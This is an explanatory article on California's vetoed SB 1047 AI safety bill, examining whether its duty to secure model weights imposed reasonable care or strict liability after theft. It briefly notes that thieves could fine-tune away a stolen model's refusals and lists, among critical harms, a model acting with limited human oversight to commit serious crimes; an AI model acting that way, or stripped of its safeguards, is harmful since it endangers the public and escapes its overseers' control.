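# How SB 1047's supporters argued its security duty meant reasonable care, not liability for theft

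## The bill, its sponsors, and the difference between reasonable care and strict liability

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies that train such models to protect them against theft and misuse, write and publish a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities before release, and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. The Legislature passed the bill but the governor vetoed it, so no court ever interpreted it.

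Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it promotes the bill and often helps draft it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, lists three sponsors. One is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Another is Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy. The third is Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. Its director, Teri Olle, blamed the veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

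AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the proposal to 7 February 2024. The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. Lawmakers amended the bill in August, mostly in the developers' favour, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

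AI companies were divided over the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, while Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of a system's actual risk or the setting in which people used it. He did not mention liability for theft in the message.

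### Model weights, covered models and critical harm

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version that both houses passed, defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large model consists of billions of these numbers, so someone who copies the files has the model that the developer spent a great deal of money to make.

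Most customers of a commercial model never have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. A thief who moves a copy to other machines avoids all of these controls. The bill's drafters accepted this limit and required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" only of the models and copies under their own control.

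A thief can also change the copy. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but these refusals depend on the model's weights, and further training can weaken or remove them. The bill lists the removal of safeguards as one kind of "post-training modification".

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes figures that suggest how little work it might take to remove a stolen model's safeguards. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI itself reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning (extra training on new data) with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.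 The committee used the comparison to question one of the bill's thresholds. A change in behaviour also falls far short of the loss of every safeguard. Still, a thief would avoid the expense of the original training.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had already accepted that model weights need protection. In commitments made at the White House in July 2023, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, and agreed that weights are "the most essential part of an AI system". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, reproduced these commitments. They were voluntary, and after the veto Wiener complained that nobody could enforce them.

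The bill applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would be adjusted only for inflation. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so legislators were mostly debating rules for models that did not exist yet.

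The bill classed an exact copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative", so the copy still fell within the bill's definitions even if the developer no longer controlled it.

The harms that the bill aimed to prevent were very large ones. A "critical harm" was one of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it, that is, contributed significantly to a harm that someone else carried out:

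- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducted or for which it gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
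- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The California Legislature also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model added nothing material to what that software could do. It further excluded harm that did not arise from the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. The word "storage" matters here because a thief takes weights from wherever the developer keeps them. The drafters plainly had theft in mind, since they listed it among the "safety incidents" that developers had to report, alongside inadvertent release and escape of the weights.

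### Two rules about who pays

A person who sues over an injury usually relies on one of two rules, the more common of which is negligence. In California, negligence is rooted in section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for an injury they cause another person through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. Ordinary care, also called reasonable care, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

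Suppose a shop assistant mops a floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The shop will probably have to pay, since a sign costs almost nothing. If the customer slips despite a sign in plain view, the shop will probably owe nothing for the same injury, because under negligence a court examines the shop's conduct.

The claimant must prove all four elements that the California Court of Appeal listed in *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son* (2009), which are duty, breach of duty, causation and damages. This means that the defendant must have owed the claimant some care and failed to take it, and that the failure must have caused a real loss.

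Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, however careful one was. If a defective kettle's handle comes off and boiling water scalds the buyer, the manufacturer owes compensation even if its inspectors checked every kettle. Matthews, in *Products Liability in Alaska*, reported that most American states have this rule, and that Alaska's courts have justified it partly on the grounds that a manufacturer can spread the cost across society and will have a motive to make safer goods. The buyer still has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

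For SB 1047, the choice between the two rules matters most in cases of theft. A quarry company might keep explosives in a steel store with good locks, an alarm and a night guard. Thieves might still defeat all of these and set off the explosives, wrecking nearby houses. Under negligence, the homeowners win only if they can identify something a reasonable company would have done that this one did not. Under strict liability for explosives, the company pays even if there was no such failure.

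If the lock had been broken for months and everyone at the quarry knew, the company might well lose under either strict liability or negligence. Negligence is better only for an owner who was careful and was robbed anyway.

Something close to the quarry example happened outside Anchorage in December 1973. Four young men broke into a store holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the store liable, regardless of how careful they had been. The companies argued that the store stood on land the federal government had set aside for the purpose and that it apparently met federal regulations. Neither point changed the result, because the court treated the damage as a cost of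 the business of storing explosives. The companies also argued that the thieves' crime should break the causal link between the storage and the damage. The court disagreed because thieves had broken into the companies' stores at least six times before, and the companies knew it.

Other courts have refused to go so far. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc* (1981), the Supreme Court of Indiana declined to impose strict liability for all storage of dynamite. Thieves had stolen some forty sticks from a company's plant in Kentucky, and about three weeks later dynamite exploded at a home in Indiana, roughly a hundred miles away, killing a twelve-year-old boy whose father sued. The court also found for the company on negligence, even assuming it had stored the dynamite carelessly, because the theft, the journey and the deliberate explosion came between the bad storage and the death. One judge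 dissented, arguing that people who steal dynamite are quite likely to set it off.

California's cases on theft mostly concern vehicles. Usually, an owner owes no duty to people whom a car thief injures, unless there are "special circumstances". In *Carrera*, a business left a commercial tow truck with the key in the ignition and the gate open, in a city that then had the highest rate of vehicle theft in the country. A thief took the truck and killed three people at a bus stop about a mile away. The court held that the business owed a duty of care, and left a jury to decide whether it had breached that duty and whether the breach had caused the deaths. In *Murphy v. Pina* (2025), a young man took the key to an ordinary rental car from a rack behind the counter of his grandmother's body shop and crashed nearly two weeks later, injuring his passenger. The same court held that the shop owed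 the passenger no duty.

The enrolled version of SB 1047 let the attorney general seek damages, civil penalties and injunctions. Damages are money that a defendant pays to compensate for someone's loss. A civil penalty is a fine that the state seeks in a civil suit, separately from any compensation. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Under the March 2024 version of the bill, for example, a court could have ordered a developer to delete a model and its weights.

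Wiener and the sponsors answered critics of SB 1047 by saying that the bill required reasonable care and nothing more. Some descriptions of the bill could give the impression that it imposed strict liability, which applies even when a developer is not at fault. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm, but did not mention whether the developer had to be at fault. Months earlier, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained in a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties who used the model. A thief is also a third party, though one the developer never chose to deal with. If a developer's weights were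 stolen, the question was whether it would be liable only if its security had been poor, or simply because the theft had happened.

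## What the duty to secure model weights required, and what supporters said about it

The bill's duty to protect model weights was a single sentence, section 22603(a)(1) of the enrolled text, and came first in a list of things a developer had to do before it began training a covered model. It required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe changes to it after training. The sentence doesn't mention theft or weights, but it covers weight theft because copying the weights without permission is unauthorised access. A thief who then trains away the model's refusals has also made an unsafe change.

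### The wording of the security clause

A developer complied with this sentence by implementing protections meant "to prevent" the access, misuse and changes. The word "reasonable" would have no effect if, as a strict reader might conclude, protections that failed to prevent a theft did not count. Compliance would then depend only on whether the security held, regardless of its quality.

The bill gives no examples of the administrative, technical and physical protections it required. Administrative protections would presumably include rules about which employees may copy the weights, technical ones would include encryption and access logs, and physical ones would include a locked machine room. A company with excellent software security could still have broken the rule by letting visitors walk freely near its servers.

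Lawmakers added the word "reasonable" in August. It is the standard a court would apply if a customer slipped on a shop's wet floor. The protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", so a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon needed better security than one whose model could not. This is sensible but awkward in practice, because the duty began before training, when nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do. The drafters partly addressed this by requiring developers to re-evaluate their protections every year.

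The requirements that security be "appropriate" and "reasonable" could also conflict. For a dangerous enough model, the only appropriate security might be better than any company had yet built, while "reasonable" suggests what a company can be expected to do. The bill does not give either word priority. A developer could have argued that it did all it reasonably could, and the attorney general could have replied that it should not have trained the model yet.

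The duty covered the model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer", including its backup copies. The developer had no duty to secure a copy that a thief had already taken, which would have been impossible. This limit did not excuse poor security before the theft, when the developer still controlled the weights.

Under SB 1047's security duty, the risks a developer had to consider included those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several routes of attack, including physical entry and deception, typically to establish itself in an organisation's systems and take information out. State hacking groups are the obvious example. A developer could not have defended itself by saying it had planned only for ordinary criminals. However,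 the clause treated these attackers as one of the risks that determined how much security was appropriate, and did not require developers to defeat them.

### Whether "reasonable care" is a fair paraphrase

Supporters usually said that the bill required "reasonable care". The security clause does not contain that phrase, but several nearby clauses do. A developer had to take reasonable care in testing a model and in building safeguards before releasing it. The last pre-training duty was to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The word "other" favours the supporters' reading, because it suggests that the drafters saw the earlier duties, including security, as measures of the same sort.

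The bill also told courts what to consider when deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care "as required in Section 22603", the section that contains the security clause:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

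None of these was conclusive, but a developer's lawyer would surely have cited them in a case about stolen weights, even though the clause refers to reasonable protections, not reasonable care.

The difference in wording might occasionally have mattered. Suppose a developer checks the references of a well-regarded security firm and hires it, and the firm leaves a storage server open to the internet. The developer took some care in choosing the firm, but the resulting protections were not reasonable, and the attorney general could have argued that this alone broke the clause. The paraphrase is a little too lenient toward the developer in such a case, but it is fair on the main point that a court would have judged the security rather than the mere fact of a theft.

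Some of the surrounding duties were also stricter than "reasonable care" suggests. The bill required a developer to describe in detail, in its protocol, how it would meet its obligations, and to ensure that its staff followed the protocol as written. If a company promised to keep its weights on machines with no internet connection and then didn't, it would have violated the bill even if its security was otherwise respectable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. But a developer only had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many American technical standards, and could depart from them if it had a good reason.

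The bill let developers redact their published security plans as reasonably needed to protect public safety or trade secrets, so they could leave out details that would help thieves. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

### Reporting a theft

If someone stole the weights, the developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the theft or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened, so it could not wait to finish an investigation. Unauthorised access to the weights also counted, which would cover an intruder who reached the files but may not have copied them. The duty applied only to an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", so a developer might have argued that it did not have to report the theft of a harmless model.

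Developers would have had to report a theft whether or not they had complied with the security clause, so a report would not have been an admission of fault. A company with excellent security that took a week to report a theft would have violated the bill because of the late report, not because of the theft.

### What Wiener and the sponsors said

Many opponents thought the bill required far more than reasonable care. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that an early version would require developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

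On 20 May 2024, Wiener replied to critics like these in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that he had personally rejected "automatic liability for damage caused", along with a state licence for releasing models and a right for any member of the public to sue. A developer whose tests revealed a risk of catastrophe would have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" it, since he considered reducing the risk to zero impossible. By his account, the attorney general could seek damages for catastrophic harm caused by a model only if the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

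Wiener also wrote that the enforcement provisions would apply only if a company acted "incredibly irresponsibly" or there was a real and imminent risk. The enrolled text is less favourable to developers, because a company can breach the security clause through an ordinary lapse, such as forgetting to close a former employee's account.

In July, Wiener told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that some people wanted strict liability, which he called the rule for most product liability, and that he had rejected it. He then compared AI developers to engine makers, who can be sued over a car crash if the engine's design contributed to it and someone proves they were negligent. The comparison is muddled, because a defective engine could fall under the strict rule he had just described. But it leaves little doubt that he thought the attorney general would have to prove an AI developer was negligent.

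The sponsors' website linked cybersecurity more closely to negligence. Its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* lists cybersecurity among the "basic precautions" that developers must invest in. It adds that the attorney general could act if a developer caused severe harm "by behaving irresponsibly", or if its negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. But it also says that developers must assess their own models "to ensure these outcomes will be prevented", which sounds much more like the guarantee that opponents complained about. Parts of the page describe earlier versions of the bill, and the sponsors were probably writing loosely, but a worried developer could have cited that sentence.

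In August, supporters replied to several California Democrats in Congress who had come out against the bill. In his letter to one of them, Representative Zoe Lofgren, Wiener repeated that developers who found dangerous capabilities had to take "reasonable steps to mitigate them" (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). Later that month Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, answered Lofgren and eight colleagues on the group's behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that the bill "simply requires" reasonable care in testing and reasonable precautions before release, and he corrected their claim that developers would have to follow NIST's guidance. Both men were describing what a developer does with a model it intends to release, but a thief may take a model before the developer has finished testing it.

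Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, came closest to addressing theft. In an interview recorded on 19 August for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said of the bill that "it is not strict liability". He was discussing a case in which a company publishes a model's weights and someone then cheaply removes the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. He said the company would not be liable just because its model had caused harm, but it would have to show some responsibility for misuse it could foresee. He admitted that people would have to work out over time how much testing and how many safeguards were enough.

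In the example, as in a theft, a stranger gets the weights and removes the safeguards. But a company that publishes its weights has chosen to give them away. If the bill did not make that company automatically liable, it would be odd for it to be harsher on a company that had tried to keep its weights secret.

A few days later, on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Calvin said that part of taking reasonable care "involves caring about cybersecurity", as well as testing and thinking about misuse. This seems to be the clearest link any sponsor made between the general standard and the security of a model. He did not say what would happen if a developer cared about cybersecurity and thieves got in anyway. In May, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, the host, Nathan Labenz, had summed up the duty as safety standards "so the weights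 can't leak". Calvin called Labenz's description of the bill a good summary, but it covered much more than security, and they did not discuss liability for a leak.

Economic Security California Action appears to have left this argument to the others. It joined the other two sponsors in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

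People outside the campaign more readily linked reasonable care to theft. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* described a duty to take reasonable care in creating and following a safety protocol that included "cybersecurity measures to prevent model theft". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a developer's plan had to guard against theft, but that the reasonable care standard did not require developers to "fully prevent all harms". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin for 80,000 Hours, told listeners that developers had to explain how they would take reasonable care against cyberattacks so that nobody could steal the model.

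Neither Wiener nor the sponsors said outright that a developer would owe nothing if thieves defeated reasonable security. That is an inference from the text of the security clause. The wording supports it well, and it fits everything they said about liability in general.

### The objection about sophisticated attackers

One critic, writing online as the bill headed to the governor, thought the bill's biggest flaw was its mention of advanced persistent threats. The critic argued that software has holes and people make mistakes, so a patient adversary will eventually get into any network, as has happened to well-defended government agencies, banks and defence organisations. If the bill required companies to keep such attackers out, it required the impossible, and a company would face penalties however hard it tried.

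The critic added that an attacker could first break into one of the AI company's suppliers, or into the outside auditor that the bill required the company to hire, and send the company an infected file from there. Most employees would open an attachment from their own auditor. The AI company would then be blamed, while the firm that sold it the failed security software would cite a licence agreement disclaiming all responsibility.

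The critic was quoting an earlier version of the security clause, which lacked the word "reasonable". Readers who replied still had a good answer, because that version already required protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks". A lab with appropriate protections would not have violated the clause, even if someone broke in. One of them said, in substance, that a lab would be liable for failing to protect its model, not for being hacked. The word "reasonable" in the enrolled text makes this answer stronger.

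They were also less worried about suppliers, because large AI companies can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, and an insurer would insist on better software or charge more. Security firms would make poor insurers themselves, since one flaw in a popular product could harm all of its users at once and bankrupt the firm. The critic conceded that some large customers can negotiate, but said many cannot. This dispute is about who pays after a company has been found at fault, not whether the company is liable without fault.

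The critic's better rejoinder was that after a serious breach, investigators will almost certainly blame the lab unless it can prove that its security supplier was negligent. This reverses the legal burden of proof, because the attorney general would have had to prove that the lab violated the bill. The prediction that investigators will blame the lab is harder to dismiss. Once they know how a thief got in, they can nearly always name a precaution that would have stopped the theft, and in hindsight, after a disaster, that precaution will look cheap.

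Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center and one of the bill's first public critics, raised a similar worry in his August discussion with Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution. He imagined a cyberattack carried out with an AI model's help, in which the evidence is patchy, an ambitious prosecutor brings a novel case, and a single judge sets the standard for the whole country. Calvin replied that this is how the common law works. He later said that courts are strongly inclined to find someone responsible when many people are harmed, citing the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma. He was defending the bill by pointing out that developers already faced such suits, but his remark also supports Ball's prediction.

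The bill offered developers some protection against this kind of hindsight. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, which would have made it harder to fault a company for lacking a precaution that nobody else had taken. The yearly audits would also have left a record from before the theft. A clean report would have been valuable evidence for the developer, but the attorney general's case would have been much easier if the report had listed the vulnerability the thieves used and it was still open months later.

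## How the August 2024 amendments narrowed enforcement

Most of the bill's final enforcement rules date from mid-August 2024. On 15 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with many changes from Wiener, which appeared in print on 19 August. Until then, the current text was the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The 22 August version already had the same enforcement section and security clause as the enrolled bill.

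Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, summarised the changes for the sponsors. His account is mostly accurate, though it leaves out two changes that matter for theft. These are the main differences between the July and enrolled texts:

| Provision | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks | Had to set out protections that met a duty of reasonable care |
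| Security clause | Administrative, technical and physical protections | "Reasonable" protections of the same kinds |
| Large civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for a violation from 2026 that caused harm or theft, or was an imminent risk |
| Injunctions | Only if the model had caused harm or theft, or was an imminent risk | No stated condition |
| Yearly compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
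| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Under the July text, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that following it would produce a model that did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this standard with reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. A careful developer whose plan missed an unforeseeable danger would be legally safer under the new wording. Calvin gave a similar reason for the change, noting that models can behave unexpectedly.

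The old standard was less strict than opponents suggested. Under the July text, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", and several other duties already required only reasonable measures or safeguards. The main gain for developers was probably a more familiar standard. Courts had decided many negligence cases about reasonable care, but the first judge to hear a case under SB 1047 would have had to work out what reasonable assurance meant.

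Replacing "assurance" with "care" did not change the duty to prevent theft, because the security clause had never used the phrase "reasonable assurance". A separate edit added the word "reasonable" to that clause, which had previously required only protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks". This edit, which Calvin's summary doesn't mention, seems to have first appeared in the 19 August version. Mowshowitz quoted the clause with the new word, and his copy still contained some crossed-out words from the July text, so he must have been reading the first version printed after the committee's vote.

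When Wiener told critics in May and July that the bill asked for reasonable precautions, its security clause did not yet contain the word "reasonable." The supporters' argument was still defensible, since protections can be appropriate without being perfect, but the text supported it less than it did by September.

The August amendments also wrote four factors for judging reasonable care into the enforcement section itself, from the quality of the developer's protocol to its management of risks. The July text had included similar factors only as material for the model jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division was to draft and submit to the Judicial Council, the body that sets rules for California's courts. The council could have rejected those instructions. Under the amended bill, the factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's protocol would not by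 itself have decided a case.

### What the attorney general could seek under section 22606

Section 22606 of the California Legislature's enrolled text let only the attorney general sue. The July version had also let the Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower protections. In both versions, an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order. People harmed by a stolen model could not have sued under the bill, but it did not affect their rights under other laws.

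The largest penalties now depended on harm. The attorney general could seek them only for a violation that did one of the following:

- caused death or bodily harm to another person;
- caused harm to property;
- caused "theft or misappropriation of property";
- constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

This is a much lower bar than critical harm. One injured person could have been enough.

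The words about theft also appeared in the July text, as a condition for injunctions, but there the *model* had to have caused the theft, for instance by emptying people's bank accounts. In the enrolled text, the *violation* had to cause it. Poor security that lets someone copy the weights fits that description well, if weights count as property. On this reading, the attorney general could have sought a penalty as soon as thieves took the weights, before anyone used them to hurt people. The drafters may not have intended this, and a court might have decided that the phrase covered only thefts from someone other than the developer. Under either reading, a developer that had complied with the bill would have owed no penalty, because there would have been no violation.

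The penalty for a first violation could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices when the training took place. For any later violation the limit was 30 percent. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the sums are:

- first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million;
- later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million.

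A court could have ordered less than these maximum penalties. The calculation excluded salaries, data and everything else the developer had spent, as well as the size of the harm. After a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage, a $20 million penalty would have equalled 4 percent of the loss. Damages were separate, and after a catastrophe they would probably have been far larger than the penalty. The attorney general could also have sought legal fees and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

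Calvin wrote that developers could now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The Future of Life Institute told journalists the same in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), and the law firm Morgan Lewis gave the same account in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). They were right about the large penalties, but a smaller penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers did not depend on harm. If a developer had fired an engineer for telling the attorney general that its weights were badly guarded, the state could have sought that penalty even if nobody stole the weights.

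The amendments removed the bill's explicit limit on injunctions. Under the July version, a court could have ordered a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or theft, or was an imminent risk. The enrolled text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the things the attorney general could seek. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires.) Calvin called this a simplification, arguing that California law already limits injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He also noted that the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, although a court could still have granted any other relief it thought appropriate.

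In effect, lawmakers moved the harm condition from injunctions to penalties. The attorney general could no longer seek a large fine for carelessness that had not yet caused harm, unless it posed an imminent risk. But it became easier, at least on paper, to get a court order requiring the developer to stop being careless. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a court requiring a developer to fix "an egregious vulnerability". A hole in the security around a model's weights would be an obvious example.

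Removing the perjury penalty made less difference. Under the July text, a senior officer had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an officer who honestly misjudged the company's security would not have committed perjury. The August version replaced this certification with a signed statement to the attorney general, and Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

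Lawmakers dropped the Frontier Model Division, which would have been a new office with its own staff and fees. They gave three of its jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the division could only have issued guidance. Lawmakers also moved the first outside audits two years earlier, a change that Calvin's summary omits. Earlier audits strengthened the bill's protection of model weights, because an auditor might find a weakness before a thief did.

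### Wiener's "if and only if" claim

On 1 July, before the August amendments, Wiener's (2024) *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* answered two of the bill's most vocal opponents, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Wiener wrote that the bill allowed the attorney general to sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

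The bill did not say that. The text that day was the 20 June version, which let the attorney general sue anyone found to be violating the bill. A court could award a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, or 30 percent for a later violation, even if no one had been harmed. Penalties could not apply to violations before 2026. Injunctions required harm or an imminent risk, but the harm could be far smaller than a catastrophe. The version published two days after Wiener's letter rearranged these rules but still did not require harm for penalties. Under either version, a developer that protected its weights badly in 2026 could have faced a large penalty without a theft or a catastrophe.

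Wiener was comparing the bill with ordinary lawsuits, in which people seek compensation after a loss. If he meant only suits for damages, he was closer to the truth. But he said "if and only if", which allows no exceptions, while accusing his opponents of inaccuracy.

The August amendments made his description of the bill more accurate, but it was still incorrect. The large penalties now usually required some harm, though not a catastrophe, and courts could issue an injunction without any harm.

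He was more accurate about fault. The June, July and enrolled texts all required the attorney general to show a violation, so a catastrophe alone was never enough for liability. He was wrong about how early the state could act, which is a good reason to check his descriptions against the text, but this does not undermine the claim that a careful developer would not have been liable for a theft.

### Anthropic's request and the objections that remained

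On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company asked them to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than have the state decide what companies should do about hypothetical ones. An online discussion of the letter, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, singled out this request as "particularly concerning".

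There is a decent argument for Anthropic's approach. A company that expects to pay for the harm a theft causes has a reason to find the best security it can, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. But this works only if the company expects investigators to trace the harm to its model and could afford the damages. A thief has a strong reason to hide where a model came from, and the damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed what the company is worth.

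The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it asked for. They made the large penalties depend on harm or imminent risk and eliminated the Frontier Model Division. But they left other complaints unaddressed, including its view that 72 hours was too little time to report incidents.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August. The Longterm Wiki reports that he thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), one of his reasons was that linking safety protocols to liability would encourage companies to deal with foreseeable risks early. He still had doubts about the Government Operations Agency's power over audits.

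In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) also objected that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. It called this "substantially narrower" than the earlier version's pre-harm enforcement, but "still a vector for overreach". The comparison is fair for enforcement as a whole, though the July wording on injunctions was narrower than the August wording. Anthropic's view of SB 1047 was less favorable by the following year, when it endorsed SB 53, a later bill of Wiener's that relied on disclosure, and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

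Some supporters thought the amendments gave away too much. Mowshowitz still called the result the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get, but he wrote that the compromises would "weaken the upside protections of the bill somewhat". He read the amended bill as allowing only an injunction against a developer that failed to take reasonable care but caused no harm. This criticism is strongest for theft, because nobody can take back copied weights and a fine afterwards does not help. Injunctions and audits could have made up for part of the lost protection if the attorney general learned of a weakness in time and was willing to go to court over it.

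Opponents thought the amendments did not go far enough. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker published on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited lawmakers with adding flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design. Business groups were harsher. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* of 23 August, they told legislators that the changes did not address most of their main concerns and left developers with "untenable liability risks". They compared the bill to a law requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody could misuse an engine, and holding the designers "automatically liable" for any harm even if the engine had no defect. In July, Wiener had used engine makers as an example to argue the opposite.

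The text does not support the word "automatically", since every remedy in section 22606 required a violation. The groups' better question was whether a developer can ever reasonably go ahead if it cannot rule out that some third party will one day cause a catastrophe with its model. Under ordinary negligence law it can, because reasonable care has never meant removing every risk. Lawmakers had come close to stating this outright in the July text's definition of "reasonable assurance". They later dropped both the phrase and its definition, and the enrolled bill had no equivalent sentence for reasonable care.

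## When a developer would have had to pay for harm after a theft

To win damages after a theft of model weights, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer breached a duty in the bill and that the breach caused someone harm. The California Legislature's enrolled text stated only the breach requirement. It allowed a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and listed "monetary damages" among what the attorney general could recover. The requirements to prove harm and causation come from ordinary law, as in any negligence claim.

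In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener described damages as a remedy for catastrophic harm. Although the enrolled bill used "critical harm" to define the risks developers had to guard against, it did not make such harm a condition of damages, so the state could arguably have sought compensation for a much smaller loss. The bill directed civil penalties to a state law enforcement fund but did not set out how damages would reach the people who had suffered the loss.

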